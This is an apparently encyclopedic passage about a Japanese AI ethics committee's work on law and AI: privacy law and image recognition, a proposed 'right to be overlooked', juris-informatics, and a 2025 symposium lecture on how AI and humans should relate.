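Committee members had been thinking about law since the committee's early years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2016), Matsuo and Nishida pointed out that some legal concepts depend on how good the available software is. Japanese privacy law, for example, protects information that can identify a person. Someone in a blurred photograph may be unrecognisable to the human eye but identifiable by a good recognition program, so the photograph could gain legal protection when the software improves. The article also raised the possibility of a "right to be overlooked", since street cameras with AI could catch every trivial traffic offence that the police now miss.

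In 2024, Takeda, Ken Satoh and others published "Juris-Informatics: Law for AI and Law of AI". Juris-informatics is the joint study of law and computing.

On 8 December 2025 he lectured at 日本工学会's symposium on the ethics of AI agents. The title of his lecture translates roughly as "How AI and humans should relate to each other in a society with AI". The programme links to video recordings but gives only the lecture's title. The other two speakers were Nobutsugu Kanzaki, who treated the ethics of AI agents as an extension of information ethics, and Yoshinori Kitahara, who explained how generative AI works and the ethical questions it raises. All three then joined a panel discussion.

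Gal had asked the committee much the same question in 2017, whether people should treat AI as an equal, a servant or a superior. In that discussion, Takeda spoke about the duties of researchers and left the question of AI's status to others.
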